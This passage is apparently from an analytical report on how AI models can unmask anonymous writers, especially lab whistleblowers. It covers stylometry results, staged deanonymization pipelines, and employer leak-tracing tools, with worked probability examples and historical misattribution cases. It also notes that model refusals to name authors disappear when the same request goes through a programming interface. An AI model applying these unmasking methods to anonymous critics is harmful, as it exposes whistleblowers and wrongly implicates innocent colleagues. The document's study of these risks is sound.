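These figures imply that the confident quarter contained about 80% of all its correct answers. Only about 7% of the remaining answers were correct. A searcher who discards every answer below the threshold therefore loses few correct names and removes nearly all the wrong ones. Fable 5.2's stated confidence tends to be too low, which is why a threshold as low as 25% works. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence.

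This depends heavily on the model. At the same threshold, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, while Argon and Sol were right slightly more than half the time. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, and its accuracy was 5%.

Another way to check an AI's answer is to ask it again. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 name the author of each of 1,240 Reddit comments five times. It was right all five times on 25% of them and wrong all five times on 63%. When it was wrong, it often gave a different name each time. It gave the same answer in every run for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were correct, so a repeated name deserves to be taken seriously but can still be wrong.

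The 87% figure also comes from a particular mix of writers, some of whom were well represented in the models' training data. An employer with one unsigned memo doesn't know whether the model could recognise its author's writing. In an invented example, a lab collects 100 unsigned memos, 20 by well-known researchers and 80 by people whose writing was not in the model's training data. For the researchers' memos, the model gives ten confident names, nine of them right. For the other 80 it gives only four, but all are wrong, which lowers its overall precision from 90% to 64%. The same problem arises at any company where most employees have published little. When the model names the wrong person, it will often be a colleague who publishes a lot.

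Somebody could also cause such a mistake on purpose. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the community. They then asked the same model who had written them. For 166 of the users, Opus 5.5 had both reported knowing the user and identified their real comments. It attributed at least one of the fakes to the intended target for 74 of these users (45%). The researchers didn't test whether the fakes would fool people who know the target. But an employer that relies on a model's answer could blame a well-known researcher for a complaint that somebody else wrote in that researcher's style.

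A model's explanation of its answer may make a wrong name more convincing. Desai and colleagues had Argon use web search to check 5,414 factual claims from four models' explanations of their answers on ICML reviews, and it found support for 96% of them. An explanation can therefore get a researcher's field, employer and past papers right and still name the wrong author. A manager who confirms those details still doesn't know whether that researcher wrote the memo.

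### Models and human readers

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* compares AI models with human readers, though on an easier task and with much weaker models. The models and people saw the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five names, one belonging to an author and four to researchers who work on similar topics. The best model ranked the real author first 42% of the time, and human readers did so 11% of the time.

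The human readers did worse than chance, since picking one of five names at random would be right 20% of the time. They were 20 graduate researchers in machine learning and related fields who judged five papers each, and random guessing would produce 11 or fewer correct answers out of 100 only about 1% of the time. They may have favoured familiar names, or something in the set-up may have misled them. Senior researchers who know their colleagues' work might do better, a possibility noted in the study. The model was about twice as accurate as chance, which is a safer claim than its fourfold advantage over people.

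Qwen2.5-72B may have seen some of the papers during training. They date from January 2024 to October 2025, and the study puts both models' training cutoffs in 2023, but Qwen2.5-72B was released in September 2024, after the earliest papers. The other model, Llama 3-70B, scored about 40% on the same kind of list and 37% when the wrong names were more similar to the real author. When the four wrong names came from unrelated fields, Qwen2.5-72B reached 69%, which suggests that it relied mostly on matching topics to people.

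Two of the findings matter for staff who aren't famous. The models were almost as good at finding a paper's least published author as its most published one. They could also narrow the list when they couldn't settle on one name. About two of the five names usually accounted for at least half of Qwen2.5-72B's total confidence, and the real author was one of them 62% of the time.

In early trials, these models had to name an author without a list of candidates, and their answers were so patchy that the researchers gave up on this design. Fable 5.2 can now correctly identify who wrote more than half of the ICML reviews without a list, and its accuracy is higher with one.

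### Writers who tested themselves

Many people first heard of this ability through informal tests in April 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes giving the model 125 words from an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. It named her as the author, and did the same with a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly guessed other writers.

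Piper used a private chat mode, asked a friend to repeat the test on his computer, and tried the programming interface. These precautions seem to have been necessary. One of her readers at first got a series of other names, then noticed a list of favourite writers in their account settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper.

Other writers had similar results with different amounts of text. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who found that the model needed 1,441 words of an old romance novel and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel to identify her. The blogger Jeff Kaufman tested models from three companies on two short passages from unpublished posts and part of an email to a local dance organisation, and all of them named him each time. None identified him from four drafts of college application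 essays from 2003, so writing from long ago may be harder to identify.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. A commenter on *Claude knows who you are* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a thousand people might try the test each week and only the ten who succeed would write about it. One of Piper's readers suggested that the model may also be more likely to name writers who are known to play such guessing games. Neither objection applies to the ICML test, which counted every answer and used texts by people who weren't testing themselves.

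The model's failures in Piper's tests are more useful for thinking about a workplace. It couldn't identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names from passages they had written. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named Piper and another member of the group, both close friends of the real writer. Piper thinks that people pick up stylistic habits from those around them. If so, a model given an unpublished engineer's memo of complaint might name a better-known colleague on the same team, who would then be wrongly suspected of writing it.

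### Who at a lab is exposed?

Researchers who publish papers, review for conferences and write blogs are most at risk from this kind of search. Many of them belong to the same professional community as the ICML reviewers, and their names appear in the places that seem to make a writer familiar to a model. Deleting a blog doesn't remove it from a model that has already been trained on it. Asking an AI to rewrite the text only partly reduces the risk.

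An engineer who has published nothing is much safer. If Mara has no papers, blog or busy forum account, a model has almost nothing to connect her memo to. Her years of internal messages don't change this unless they are in the model's training data, but they matter a great deal once her employer starts comparing them with the memo.

Many employees fall somewhere in between. A model may have a little information about someone with two workshop papers and an old forum account, and extra reasoning effort made the most difference in identifying such people. Their risk of being identified can also grow after they write the report. The ICML reviews were six years old when Fable 5.2 named the right writer for 55% of them, and anyone who has kept an unsigned memo from 2024 can try it on each new model.

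No published study has measured how often AI can identify who wrote real whistleblower reports. Such a test would be hard to run, since researchers rarely know who wrote an anonymous report and could harm the people they identified. The results for peer reviews may overstate AI's accuracy on whistleblower reports, because a review reveals its writer's expertise, while a report may describe a meeting in plain language or be edited by a lawyer first. But a long complaint about a technical failure also reveals expertise, so a model could probably identify a safety researcher who wrote one about as well as it identifies a reviewer.

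## Can a pseudonymous critic be linked to a real name?

In the Reddit tests by Desai and colleagues, a correct answer gave only a username. A searcher who finds "tidewater", Mara's pseudonym, still has to find out who owns the account. This is a different task, because the searcher can now read everything Mara has posted under that name, and each post may add a fact about her.

The most detailed study of this task is *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026). Lermen, Swanson and colleagues first had an AI agent search the open web for the owners of accounts, then built a more controlled system that matches accounts to people in a fixed candidate pool.

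### Searching the web for the owner

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search, over many steps. To check the agent's answers, Lermen and colleagues needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames, personal websites and anything else that directly identified the user. It kept broader facts, such as institutions, interests and the names of colleagues.

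From these summaries, the agent identified 226 of the 338 users (67%). It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost $1 to $4, and Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

The agent did less well in two small tests on Reddit. In one, it identified 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong names. In the other, it identified 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice on a software engineering forum and gave one wrong name. Many of the career posts were about generic topics and didn't mention an employer, project or qualification that set the writer apart.

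### The four stages

Because it is hard to tell how much of the agent's success came from the language model and how much from the search engine, Lermen and colleagues also built a system with four separate stages, called Extract, Search, Reason and Calibrate. Its main test works in the opposite direction, from a known person to an unknown account. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users, as an employer could do with a staff list.

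In the Extract stage, a language model reads an account's posts and writes a short biography. Suppose tidewater mentioned a local tram strike in January, an old job in medical imaging in April and a cello lesson in July. Each post reveals little about Mara on its own, but the biography combines all three facts.

In the Search stage, the system uses general-purpose embeddings to compare the LinkedIn biography with the biographies of all 89,000 accounts and keeps the 100 closest. This is fast, but the right account often isn't at the top of the list.

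In the Reason stage, a cheap language model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely account, or none. A stronger model then checks that match in detail. This check might show, for example, that the candidate was still at school in the year tidewater claimed to be managing a team.

In the Calibrate stage, the stronger model rates its confidence in the match. The searcher discards every match rated below a chosen threshold, so the search may give no answer.

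Lermen and colleagues compared their system with a well-known older method. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. For the LinkedIn test, Lermen and colleagues adapted this method to a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. It scores how well two profiles match:

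$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{total weight of shared attributes}}{\text{total weight of attributes in either profile}},\qquad \text{weight}=\frac{1}{\log(1+n)}$$

Each attribute has its own weight, and $n$ is the number of users who have it, so rare attributes weigh more. If 20,000 users know Python and five have worked for a certain small company, working there counts about 5.5 times as much as knowing Python. But the method can't use a detail such as a tram strike or a cello lesson unless somebody has put it on the list of attributes.

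| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and Search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The language model's reasoning helps most when the searcher wants to be nearly certain. The 45.1% recall is only a rough figure, though. It represents 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only about four wrong ones, so a few different answers could change the result a lot. In a separate experiment with the same number of accounts, recall at 99% precision was 33%. Both figures are hundreds of times higher than the older method's.

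A larger pool of candidate accounts gave people only modest protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 accounts to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project recall of about 45% with a million accounts, but nobody has tested this.

### How clues add up

Suppose a searcher knows that tidewater works at Mara's lab, which has 800 employees. Her posts contain three facts about her, each true of one employee in ten. The first fact leaves 80 people, the second leaves eight, and the third leaves about one. In practice, the pool usually shrinks more slowly because facts overlap. For example, people who went to the same university are also more likely to live in the same city. But one very unusual fact can shrink the pool much faster.

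Lermen and colleagues measured this effect with film discussions on Reddit. They took 9,781 people who had posted in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. The system then had to match each person's two accounts using only what they had written about films.

| Films mentioned in both halves | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
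|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

People who mention more films probably also write more about each one, so the number of films may not explain the whole increase. Still, ten opinions about films, which are about as harmless as disclosures get, were enough to link almost half of the users.

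It takes fewer facts to identify someone when the facts are precise. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a few of a person's Netflix ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records they came from. GPT-5 found the right record 99% of the time with eight ratings. With two, it found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method. This task was easier than the Reddit one because the pool was smaller and every rating came with a score and a date.

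### The Anthropic interviews

Clues can also build up within a single conversation. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. The company had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. For six of these, an AI agent with web search found the publication. Some were theses, which have only one author, so finding them identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

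In several cases, the scientist's first answer didn't reveal enough to identify them, but their answers to the interviewer's follow-up questions supplied the rest. Mara could make the same mistake by answering readers' questions under a tidewater post. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the publication of their interviews and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

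Other researchers repeated the exercise. Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the interviews, and their agent named 11 people, nine of whom they judged to be correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and repeated the promising searches up to four times. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of the four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4%. None of these researchers had a list of the real names, so they can't be sure that their matches are right, even when several runs agree, because an agent can repeat the same mistake.

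To get around this problem, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models correctly named 47% to 48% of them. Professors were the easiest to identify. When only confident answers were counted, the models identified 51% of professors on average but 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that this is because a professor's university, research area and publications are all public and together point to one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with a large cast. Lab researchers who publish are much more like professors in this respect.

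### Why a new writing style isn't enough

Lermen and colleagues' system relies mainly on content, not style. This is clearest in their LinkedIn test, where the system reduced each profile to facts such as jobs and schools, which leave almost no writing style to compare. If Mara had a chatbot rewrite every tidewater post, the posts would still mention the tram strike, the imaging job and the cello.

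Wen and Li tested several ways to disguise 143 of their artificial interviews, for each of which at least one model had already named the right person. On the original texts, the models named the right person 75% of the time on average. Masking names of people, places and organisations reduced this to 62%, and paraphrasing the masked text reduced it to 46%. The strongest models still identified about two thirds of the people after paraphrasing. The paraphrasing changed only 1.5% of the characters, so a thorough rewrite might protect people better.

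False details worked better than paraphrasing. When Wen and Li replaced true facts about a person with plausible false ones, accuracy fell to 34%. Some models detected that the facts were inconsistent, treated this as a sign of errors in the transcript, and still named the right person. A whistleblower can give a false hobby or home town, but changing the facts of her complaint would make it untrue.

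### Linking one text to another

Suppose Mara never mentions her life when writing as tidewater, but also writes a blog under her own name. A searcher could then look for other texts by the same writer instead of biographical clues, and would learn her name if one of those texts was signed with it.

Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, developed a method for matching an unsigned text to others by the same writer in pools of tens of thousands of texts. A language model can't read so many texts at once, so the method runs a knockout tournament. In the main test, embeddings first reduced the pool to the 2,000 texts most similar to the unsigned one. The method then shuffled these into groups of ten, and a language model picked the two in each group most likely to be by the same writer as the unsigned text. This left 400 texts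 after the first round, 80 after the second and 16 after the third.

A text earns points each time the model picks it, with more points in later rounds. The system runs five tournaments with different random groups, so one bad decision doesn't permanently remove the right text. It then lists the texts with the highest totals. In the test on peer reviews, each tournament cost about $1 and took two to three minutes.

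Zhang and Zhang counted a search as successful if the list contained at least one other text by the same writer.

| Texts | Size of the pool | Success in top 5 | Success in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous peer reviews | About 27,000 to 76,000, depending on the year | 28% | 44% |
| Blog posts | 15,000 | 74% | 94% |
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 8,700 | 74% | 88% |

The peer reviews, from a large machine-learning conference, are the most relevant of the three to lab staff but also the weakest evidence, because the test had only nine volunteers and 25 cases. The 44% success rate is therefore 11 cases, and a larger test could easily give a third or more than half. For comparison, a random list of 20 reviews would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The email result is a little less impressive than it looks, because each person had written 50 of the emails, so a random list of 20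 would succeed about 11% of the time.

The method also returns a list of 20 texts rather than a name. It returns a list even if the writer has no other text in the pool, so the searcher still has to check every entry. But Zhang and Zhang used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now far behind the best models, so a searcher today could probably do better.

The model in these tournaments compared habits such as sentence length and word choice, so rewriting her posts might protect Mara more against this kind of matching than against the biographical search. It's hard to know how much more, because bloggers and office workers also return to the same subjects, and the model could have used those to match their writing too.

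### How far do the tests apply to a real critic?

Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn may not care much about anonymity. Even with direct identifiers removed, their posts probably reveal more than those of someone trying to hide. The Reddit tests avoid this bias, but they split one account in two, and a person may behave more consistently within one account than across a public account and a secret one. Recall for a careful critic is therefore probably lower than these figures.

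The other main caveat concerns precision. In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account in the pool, so the system never had to recognise that there was nothing to find. At a real company, most employees may have no such account. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in the terms used here is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+\pi W+(1-\pi)F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of people who have an account in the pool, $R$ is recall, $W$ is the share of people with an account there whom the system matches to the wrong one, and $F$ is the false-flag rate, the share of people without an account there whom the system matches to one.

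Suppose that $R$ is 50% and that $W$ and $F$ are both 1%. If all 800 employees at Mara's lab had accounts, the system would make 400 correct matches and eight wrong ones, for a precision of 98%. If only eight employees had accounts, the same system would make four correct matches and still about eight wrong ones, and its precision would fall to 33%.

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about the system's accuracy in such cases. From a further test on Reddit, they calculated that it could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a true match. This would require a false-flag rate of about one in a million. They may be right, but their test included only about 5,000 searches without a match, too few to measure such a low rate. If the false-flag rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%.

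Newer models increase the risk further. Lermen and colleagues used models from 2025, and agents have since become much better at collecting facts about people. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), agents answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at one eighteenth of the cost. A searcher could use such an agent to build a fuller biography of each suspect and compare it with tidewater's.

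AI companies could train their models to refuse such requests, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%, but someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave that instruction out.

### A few posts or years of them

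Suppose Mara opened the tidewater account last month and has posted four times, only about safety testing. A searcher who relies on biography has few clues. The closest evidence is probably a pair of earlier results. Recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned a single film in both places. When Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 chatbot conversations with the names removed, it could identify only one person, who belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users.

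These low figures assume that the posts contain no identifying details. If one of Mara's four posts reveals which lab she works at, the search starts with only 800 people, and a detail about the shortened test may reduce that to six. She can also give herself away without writing anything. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how reusing a nickname or profile picture across sites connects a person's accounts, and how public likes and follows can reveal opinions they have never written down.

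Mara is at much greater risk if tidewater has been posting for years. Lermen and colleagues tested whether a system could link accounts over time, using 5,000 Reddit users who had been active for at least three years. They split each user's comments into an earlier and a later account, with at least 100 comments in each, and removed a full year of comments in between. Among 10,000 candidates, the system correctly linked about a third of the users at 99% precision. So if Mara drops tidewater and comes back a year later under another name, she may still be recognisable by the same city, profession and hobbies.

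Deleting the old posts may not help either. Lermen and colleagues took the Reddit comments for this test from archives that anyone can download, and deleting a comment from Reddit doesn't remove it from copies already made.

An outsider still needs something public under Mara's real name to compare with the account, whereas her employer already has her CV. In Wen and Li's tests, even the best agent's searches turned up the right person for only 53% of the interviews. Once the right person had turned up, the agents named them 91% of the time. If Mara has no LinkedIn profile, papers or personal website, an outsider may learn a lot about tidewater and still not find her.

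## What can an employer do that an outsider cannot?

Mara's employer has a complete list of its staff, years of their messages and documents, and access logs, so unlike an outsider, it doesn't need her to have published anything.

### The staff list

Desai and colleagues measured how much a list of names helps. In their main test, Fable 5.2 had to name each reviewer without a list. For 2,000 of the ICML reviews, they repeated the test but gave the model the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers and told it that the author must be one of them. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%.

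Reviewers could opt out of the public list, and about 16% of the reviews were by people who weren't on it, so the highest possible score was 84%. When the reviewer was on the list, Fable 5.2 named the right person about nine times out of ten. For the 318 or so reviews by people not on the list, any name it chose from the list would be wrong. If it answered every time, these reviews account for about two thirds of its wrong names.

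Fable 5.2 still had no writing samples in this test. A list of names alone probably helps most with people whose writing the model has seen but whose names it doesn't readily produce. It would do little to identify an engineer like Mara, who has published nothing, so the employer needs samples of her writing.

### Years of messages

Most employers have plenty of their employees' writing. In *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, Palazzolo cites former employees who said everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly used the messaging app Slack to discuss their work. If Mara types just 200 words of messages a day, she produces about 45,000 words in a working year, seven times as much as Wang's imaginary employer had for each of its 17 suspects.

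An employer could also prepare before any complaint arrives. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) proposes a small neural network for each email sender, to check whether a message really comes from that person. Checking one person's style is easier and takes less computing than choosing among many people, which the paper suggests could make such networks practical in commercial systems. A company that installed them to catch forged emails would have a model of every employee's writing, and could run an unsigned memo through all of them.

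Stored messages also show what people think. Suppose Mara argues in her memo that a three-day test can't catch failures that appear only after a week of use. If she made the same argument in a chat channel in May, her employer could find it by using a language model to search the company's messages for the idea, even if she worded it differently. This seems to me a bigger danger to her than her punctuation, and the person running the search doesn't need to know any statistics.

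### Who had access

In February 2026, Palazzolo reported in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff give the system a news article about the company's internal affairs. The system can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information, then shows who had access to them.

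This is not stylometry. The system, as reported, compares facts with files, so a source who disguised their style would gain nothing against it.

Permission to open a file is weaker evidence than a record of opening it. In an invented case, 200 people have permission to open the plan for Mara's shortened test, but the access log shows that only 12 opened it before the story appeared. The log can miss people who heard about the plan at lunch or saw it on a colleague's screen.

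The account of OpenAI's tool comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone. The Decoder speculated that the tool might build on an internal AI agent that OpenAI engineers had recently described. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes that agent as a tool for analysing the company's own data, and VentureBeat reported that it draws on knowledge from Slack, Google Docs and Notion. Even if that guess is wrong, a company that lets an AI agent read its files for ordinary work has already built most of what a search for leakers needs.

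Labs can also shorten the list of people with access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive information and vetted staff more closely. The reported aim was to stop corporate espionage, but restricting access to a document also leaves fewer suspects when its contents appear in the press.

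### Why the size of the list matters so much

Suppose one of a lab's 3,000 employees wrote an unsigned memo, and the lab has a test that compares the memo with each employee's stored writing. The test has a 90% chance of flagging the author and a 1% chance of flagging any other employee, which is its false-flag rate.

If the lab tests everyone, it should expect to flag about 30 innocent people, and it will probably flag the author too. The probability that any one flagged person is the author is

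$$P=\frac{R}{R+(N-1)F}$$

where $N$ is the number of people tested, $R$ is the test's 90% chance of catching the author, and $F$ is the false-flag rate. For the whole company, this gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 29.99), or about 3%.

Suppose the access log then shows that only 30 people had opened the file that the memo describes, or only five.

| People tested | Innocent people flagged, on average | Probability that a flagged person is the author |
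|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 96% |

The test is equally good in all three rows. Singling out one of 3,000 people takes about 11.6 bits of information, the measure used earlier for writing habits. A flag from this test supplies about 6.5 bits, and a log that cuts the list to 30 people supplies 6.6. The log therefore narrows the search about as much as the writing test does, without any analysis of style.

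With only five people on the list, each has a 20% chance of being the author before anyone compares their writing. An outsider who ran the same test on the same memo could not get past the first row.

### Where the example is too simple

The example assumes that the test is equally likely to flag any innocent employee, but the people who opened the same file often work on the same team. They discuss the same subjects, use the same abbreviations and may have picked up each other's phrases, as Piper suspected her friends had.

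*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* offers some evidence that authors are harder to identify among similar candidates. In its five-candidate test, the shortlist was the names that made up half of the model's confidence, usually about two. It included the real author 62% of the time when all five people worked on similar problems, and 84% when the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields. With a second set of similar researchers, chosen to match the author more closely, the shortlist averaged nearly three names but included the author only 51% of the time. That is no better than picking the same number of names at random, although the model's first choice was still right more often than chance. A current model with full texts would do better, but similar candidates should still be harder to tell apart.

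Narrowing the search to people with access removes most of the innocent candidates, but those who remain may be the hardest to tell apart from the author. In the invented lab, the false-flag rate could be 1% across the company but 10% within the author's team. The lab would then flag about three innocent people among the 30 with access, and the probability that a flagged person is the author would fall from 76% to 24%.

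The employer's list of suspects may also omit the author. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), which measures how far AI rewriting hides a writer's style, uses a list that always includes the author. It notes that its results are therefore an upper bound on performance, since real searches generally can't guarantee this. At a lab, the missing author may be a contractor, a former employee, or a friend in another department who heard the story and wrote it down.

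Most of Mara's stored words may also be in chat messages such as "looks fine, merging now", which are so unlike a formal memo that the test may miss her. It could instead falsely flag a colleague who writes the team's formal documents, because the employer has formal writing by that colleague to compare with the memo. An employer can reduce the problem by comparing the memo only with reports and design documents, if each suspect has written enough of them.

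The next table shows how each complication changes the result in the invented example. All the rates are assumptions.

| Assumption | 30 people with access | 5 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 76% | 96% |
| The test flags 10% of innocent teammates | 24% | 69% |
| There is a 20% chance that the author isn't on the list | 71% | 94% |
| The test catches the author only 30% of the time | 51% | 88% |
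| All three | 8% | 36% |

Given all three complications, a flagged person on the list of five is probably innocent, even though the employer may still believe the test is 99% accurate.

A careful employer might try to confirm the result with a second AI model. In the original example with 30 people, agreement from a second, equally good test that made unrelated mistakes would raise the probability from 76% to over 99%. But language models' mistakes seem to be related. When *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* combined two models' answers, the result was barely better than the stronger model's alone, because both tended to favour the same people. Having one model revise the other's answers made them worse. If the second model repeated every mistake of the first, its agreement would leave the probability at 76%.

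An access log is much better confirmation because it doesn't depend on how people write. But the log and the model's guess can still have the same cause. If a model picks Mara because the memo shows detailed knowledge of the test, and the log shows that she opened the test plan, both may reflect that testing is her job. Her innocent colleagues on the testing team would look just as suspicious.

### The wrong official

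A case from the US government shows how these errors can combine. In September 2018, the New York Times published an opinion piece by an unnamed senior official who described resistance to President Trump inside his administration. The same writer published a book, *A Warning*, in November 2019. Sperry (2020) reported in RealClearInvestigations that a White House investigation had dropped more than 30 suspects before it settled on Victoria Coates, a deputy national security adviser.

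Sperry's unnamed sources said that investigators had run Coates's published work through authorship software and found that it matched the anonymous writer's style. The investigators had unusually good material to compare, a 260-page anonymous book and Coates's own books, columns and doctoral thesis. They also pointed to shared phrases such as "like-minded" and "clear-eyed", a shared interest in the fall of Athens, and the same literary agency. Coates was one of only a few people who had attended early meetings described in the book, and the investigators had ruled out the others.

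In October 2020, Miles Taylor, a former official in the Department of Homeland Security, said he was the author, and the newspaper and his publisher confirmed it. The investigators had concluded that the writer was a woman.

The account of the investigation relies on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how much the investigators relied on the software. A match with one suspect means little unless they know how many other officials' writing would also have matched. People who work in national security read many of the same books and use many of the same phrases. Once the investigators suspected Coates, they could also treat unrelated facts as evidence against her. Sperry reported that they took her lateness with another manuscript as a sign that she had been busy writing *A Warning*.

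Coates denied writing the book, and so did her literary agency. But the book had said its author would "strenuously deny" writing it, so Sperry treated the agency's denial as one the real author's side would also have made. An innocent lab employee would have the same difficulty, since a guilty one would also deny being the author.

Accounts differ on whether the speculation led to Coates's move to the Department of Energy in February 2020. A senior official quoted in Fortune's *Amid ‘Anonymous’ fallout, National Security Council adviser reassigned* (2020) said the two were unrelated. Axios' *First look* (2020) reported that the move came after the allegations had strained her working relationship with the national security adviser, although the White House had publicly rejected the rumours. Taylor came forward eight months after she left her old job, and The Washington Times (2020) then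 described Coates as falsely accused.

### Suspicion is enough

An employer can act on far less than proof. In the invented lab, a flag raises a person's chance of being the author from one in 3,000 to about one in 34, or 3%. A court would not convict anyone on that probability, and few employers would openly dismiss someone because of it, but a manager choosing ten people for the next sensitive project can easily leave out all 31 who were flagged. The company loses almost nothing, while about 30 innocent people miss an opportunity and never learn why.

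An employer who suspects an employee can also give them a poor performance review, remove their access to a system or move them to duller work, and each has plausible innocent explanations. Retaliation laws limit some of these actions, but an employee has to recognize an action as retaliation before challenging it on those grounds.

A denial doesn't stop an employer from openly dismissing someone either. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) describes three researchers who lost their jobs and then publicly disputed the allegations that accompanied their dismissal. They weren't anonymous, so their case isn't evidence of how well a company can identify a writer.

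A weak result can also start a longer investigation. If the test flags Mara and two colleagues, security staff can read all three people's messages, check what they printed and interview them. This may clear the two colleagues, who didn't write the memo. It may also turn up something unrelated that the company can hold against them, such as a private joke about an executive or a file sent to a personal email address. Nobody would have looked for that evidence without the false flag.

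Whether a model refuses to name a suspect depends heavily on how people use it. Desai and colleagues used Claude Code to ask Fable 5.2, in a short question, who wrote each of 500 Reddit comments. It declined 443 times, and in 422 of those cases it cited the harm of naming the wrong person. When they sent it the same comments directly through a programming interface, with longer instructions, it named somebody for 480 of them, and 181 of those names were right. A company that builds its own search tool would probably use a programming interface and see few of these refusals.

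## What has exposed anonymous insiders in practice?

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an AI lab identified a whistleblower by their writing style. The best-known attempts to unmask anonymous writers come from publishing, government and banking, and nearly all happened before language models could identify an author from a single text. These cases still let us compare style with the other traces people leave, such as printing records and postage.

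### A correct match that the author denied

In 1996 the novel *Primary Colors*, based on Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign, appeared under the name Anonymous. Early attempts to identify the author didn't produce a single suspect, so New York magazine hired Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College. Smithsonian Magazine's *Don Foster Has a Way With Words* describes how Foster used a computer to compare the phrasing and word choices of 35 possible authors. He settled on Joe Klein, a political columnist at Newsweek.

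The magazine named Klein in February, and he denied it for five months. He publicly berated the magazine's political columnist and questioned Foster's professionalism, a journalist who knew him recalled in Time's *Washington Diary*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Novel by ‘Anonymous’ Tied to Columnist*, he told a Washington Post editor that he would stake his credibility as a journalist on his denial.

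In July the Post obtained a copy of the manuscript with handwritten corrections. Maureen Casey Owens, a document examiner, compared these with Klein's handwriting and found the two "absolutely consistent throughout". On 17 July Klein admitted at a press conference that he had written the book.

Time (2013) recounted that Klein had planned to stay anonymous unless "tangible evidence" linked him to the novel. He apparently counted handwriting as tangible evidence, but not a correct style match. But a manager who had Foster's result in February, as the magazine did, could have acted on it then.

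Foster also worked under easy conditions. He had a whole novel to analyse, a columnist's published writing to compare it with, and a list of suspects that included the author. The encyclopedia entry *Klein, Joseph 1946- (Joe Klein)* notes that people had suggested Klein before Foster began, so it is hard to tell how much the computer analysis helped to identify him.

### Two years of wrong guesses

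The New York Times published the anonymous op-ed on 5 September 2018, knowing who wrote it. Two days later, President Trump called for the Justice Department to investigate the author, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. White House investigators reportedly came to believe, wrongly, that Victoria Coates had written it, and others had been wrongly suspected before her.

Many readers of the anonymous 2018 New York Times op-ed noticed the rather unusual word "lodestar". Vice President Mike Pence had used it in at least two speeches the year before, Fortune (2018) reported, and his office had to deny that he was the author. Specialists were more cautious, and some thought the writer might have planted the word to mislead people. AP's *Word Sleuths Pore Over NYT Op-Ed For Clues* quoted their advice to look at small words such as "of" and "but", as Mosteller and Wallace had done with the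 Federalist Papers.

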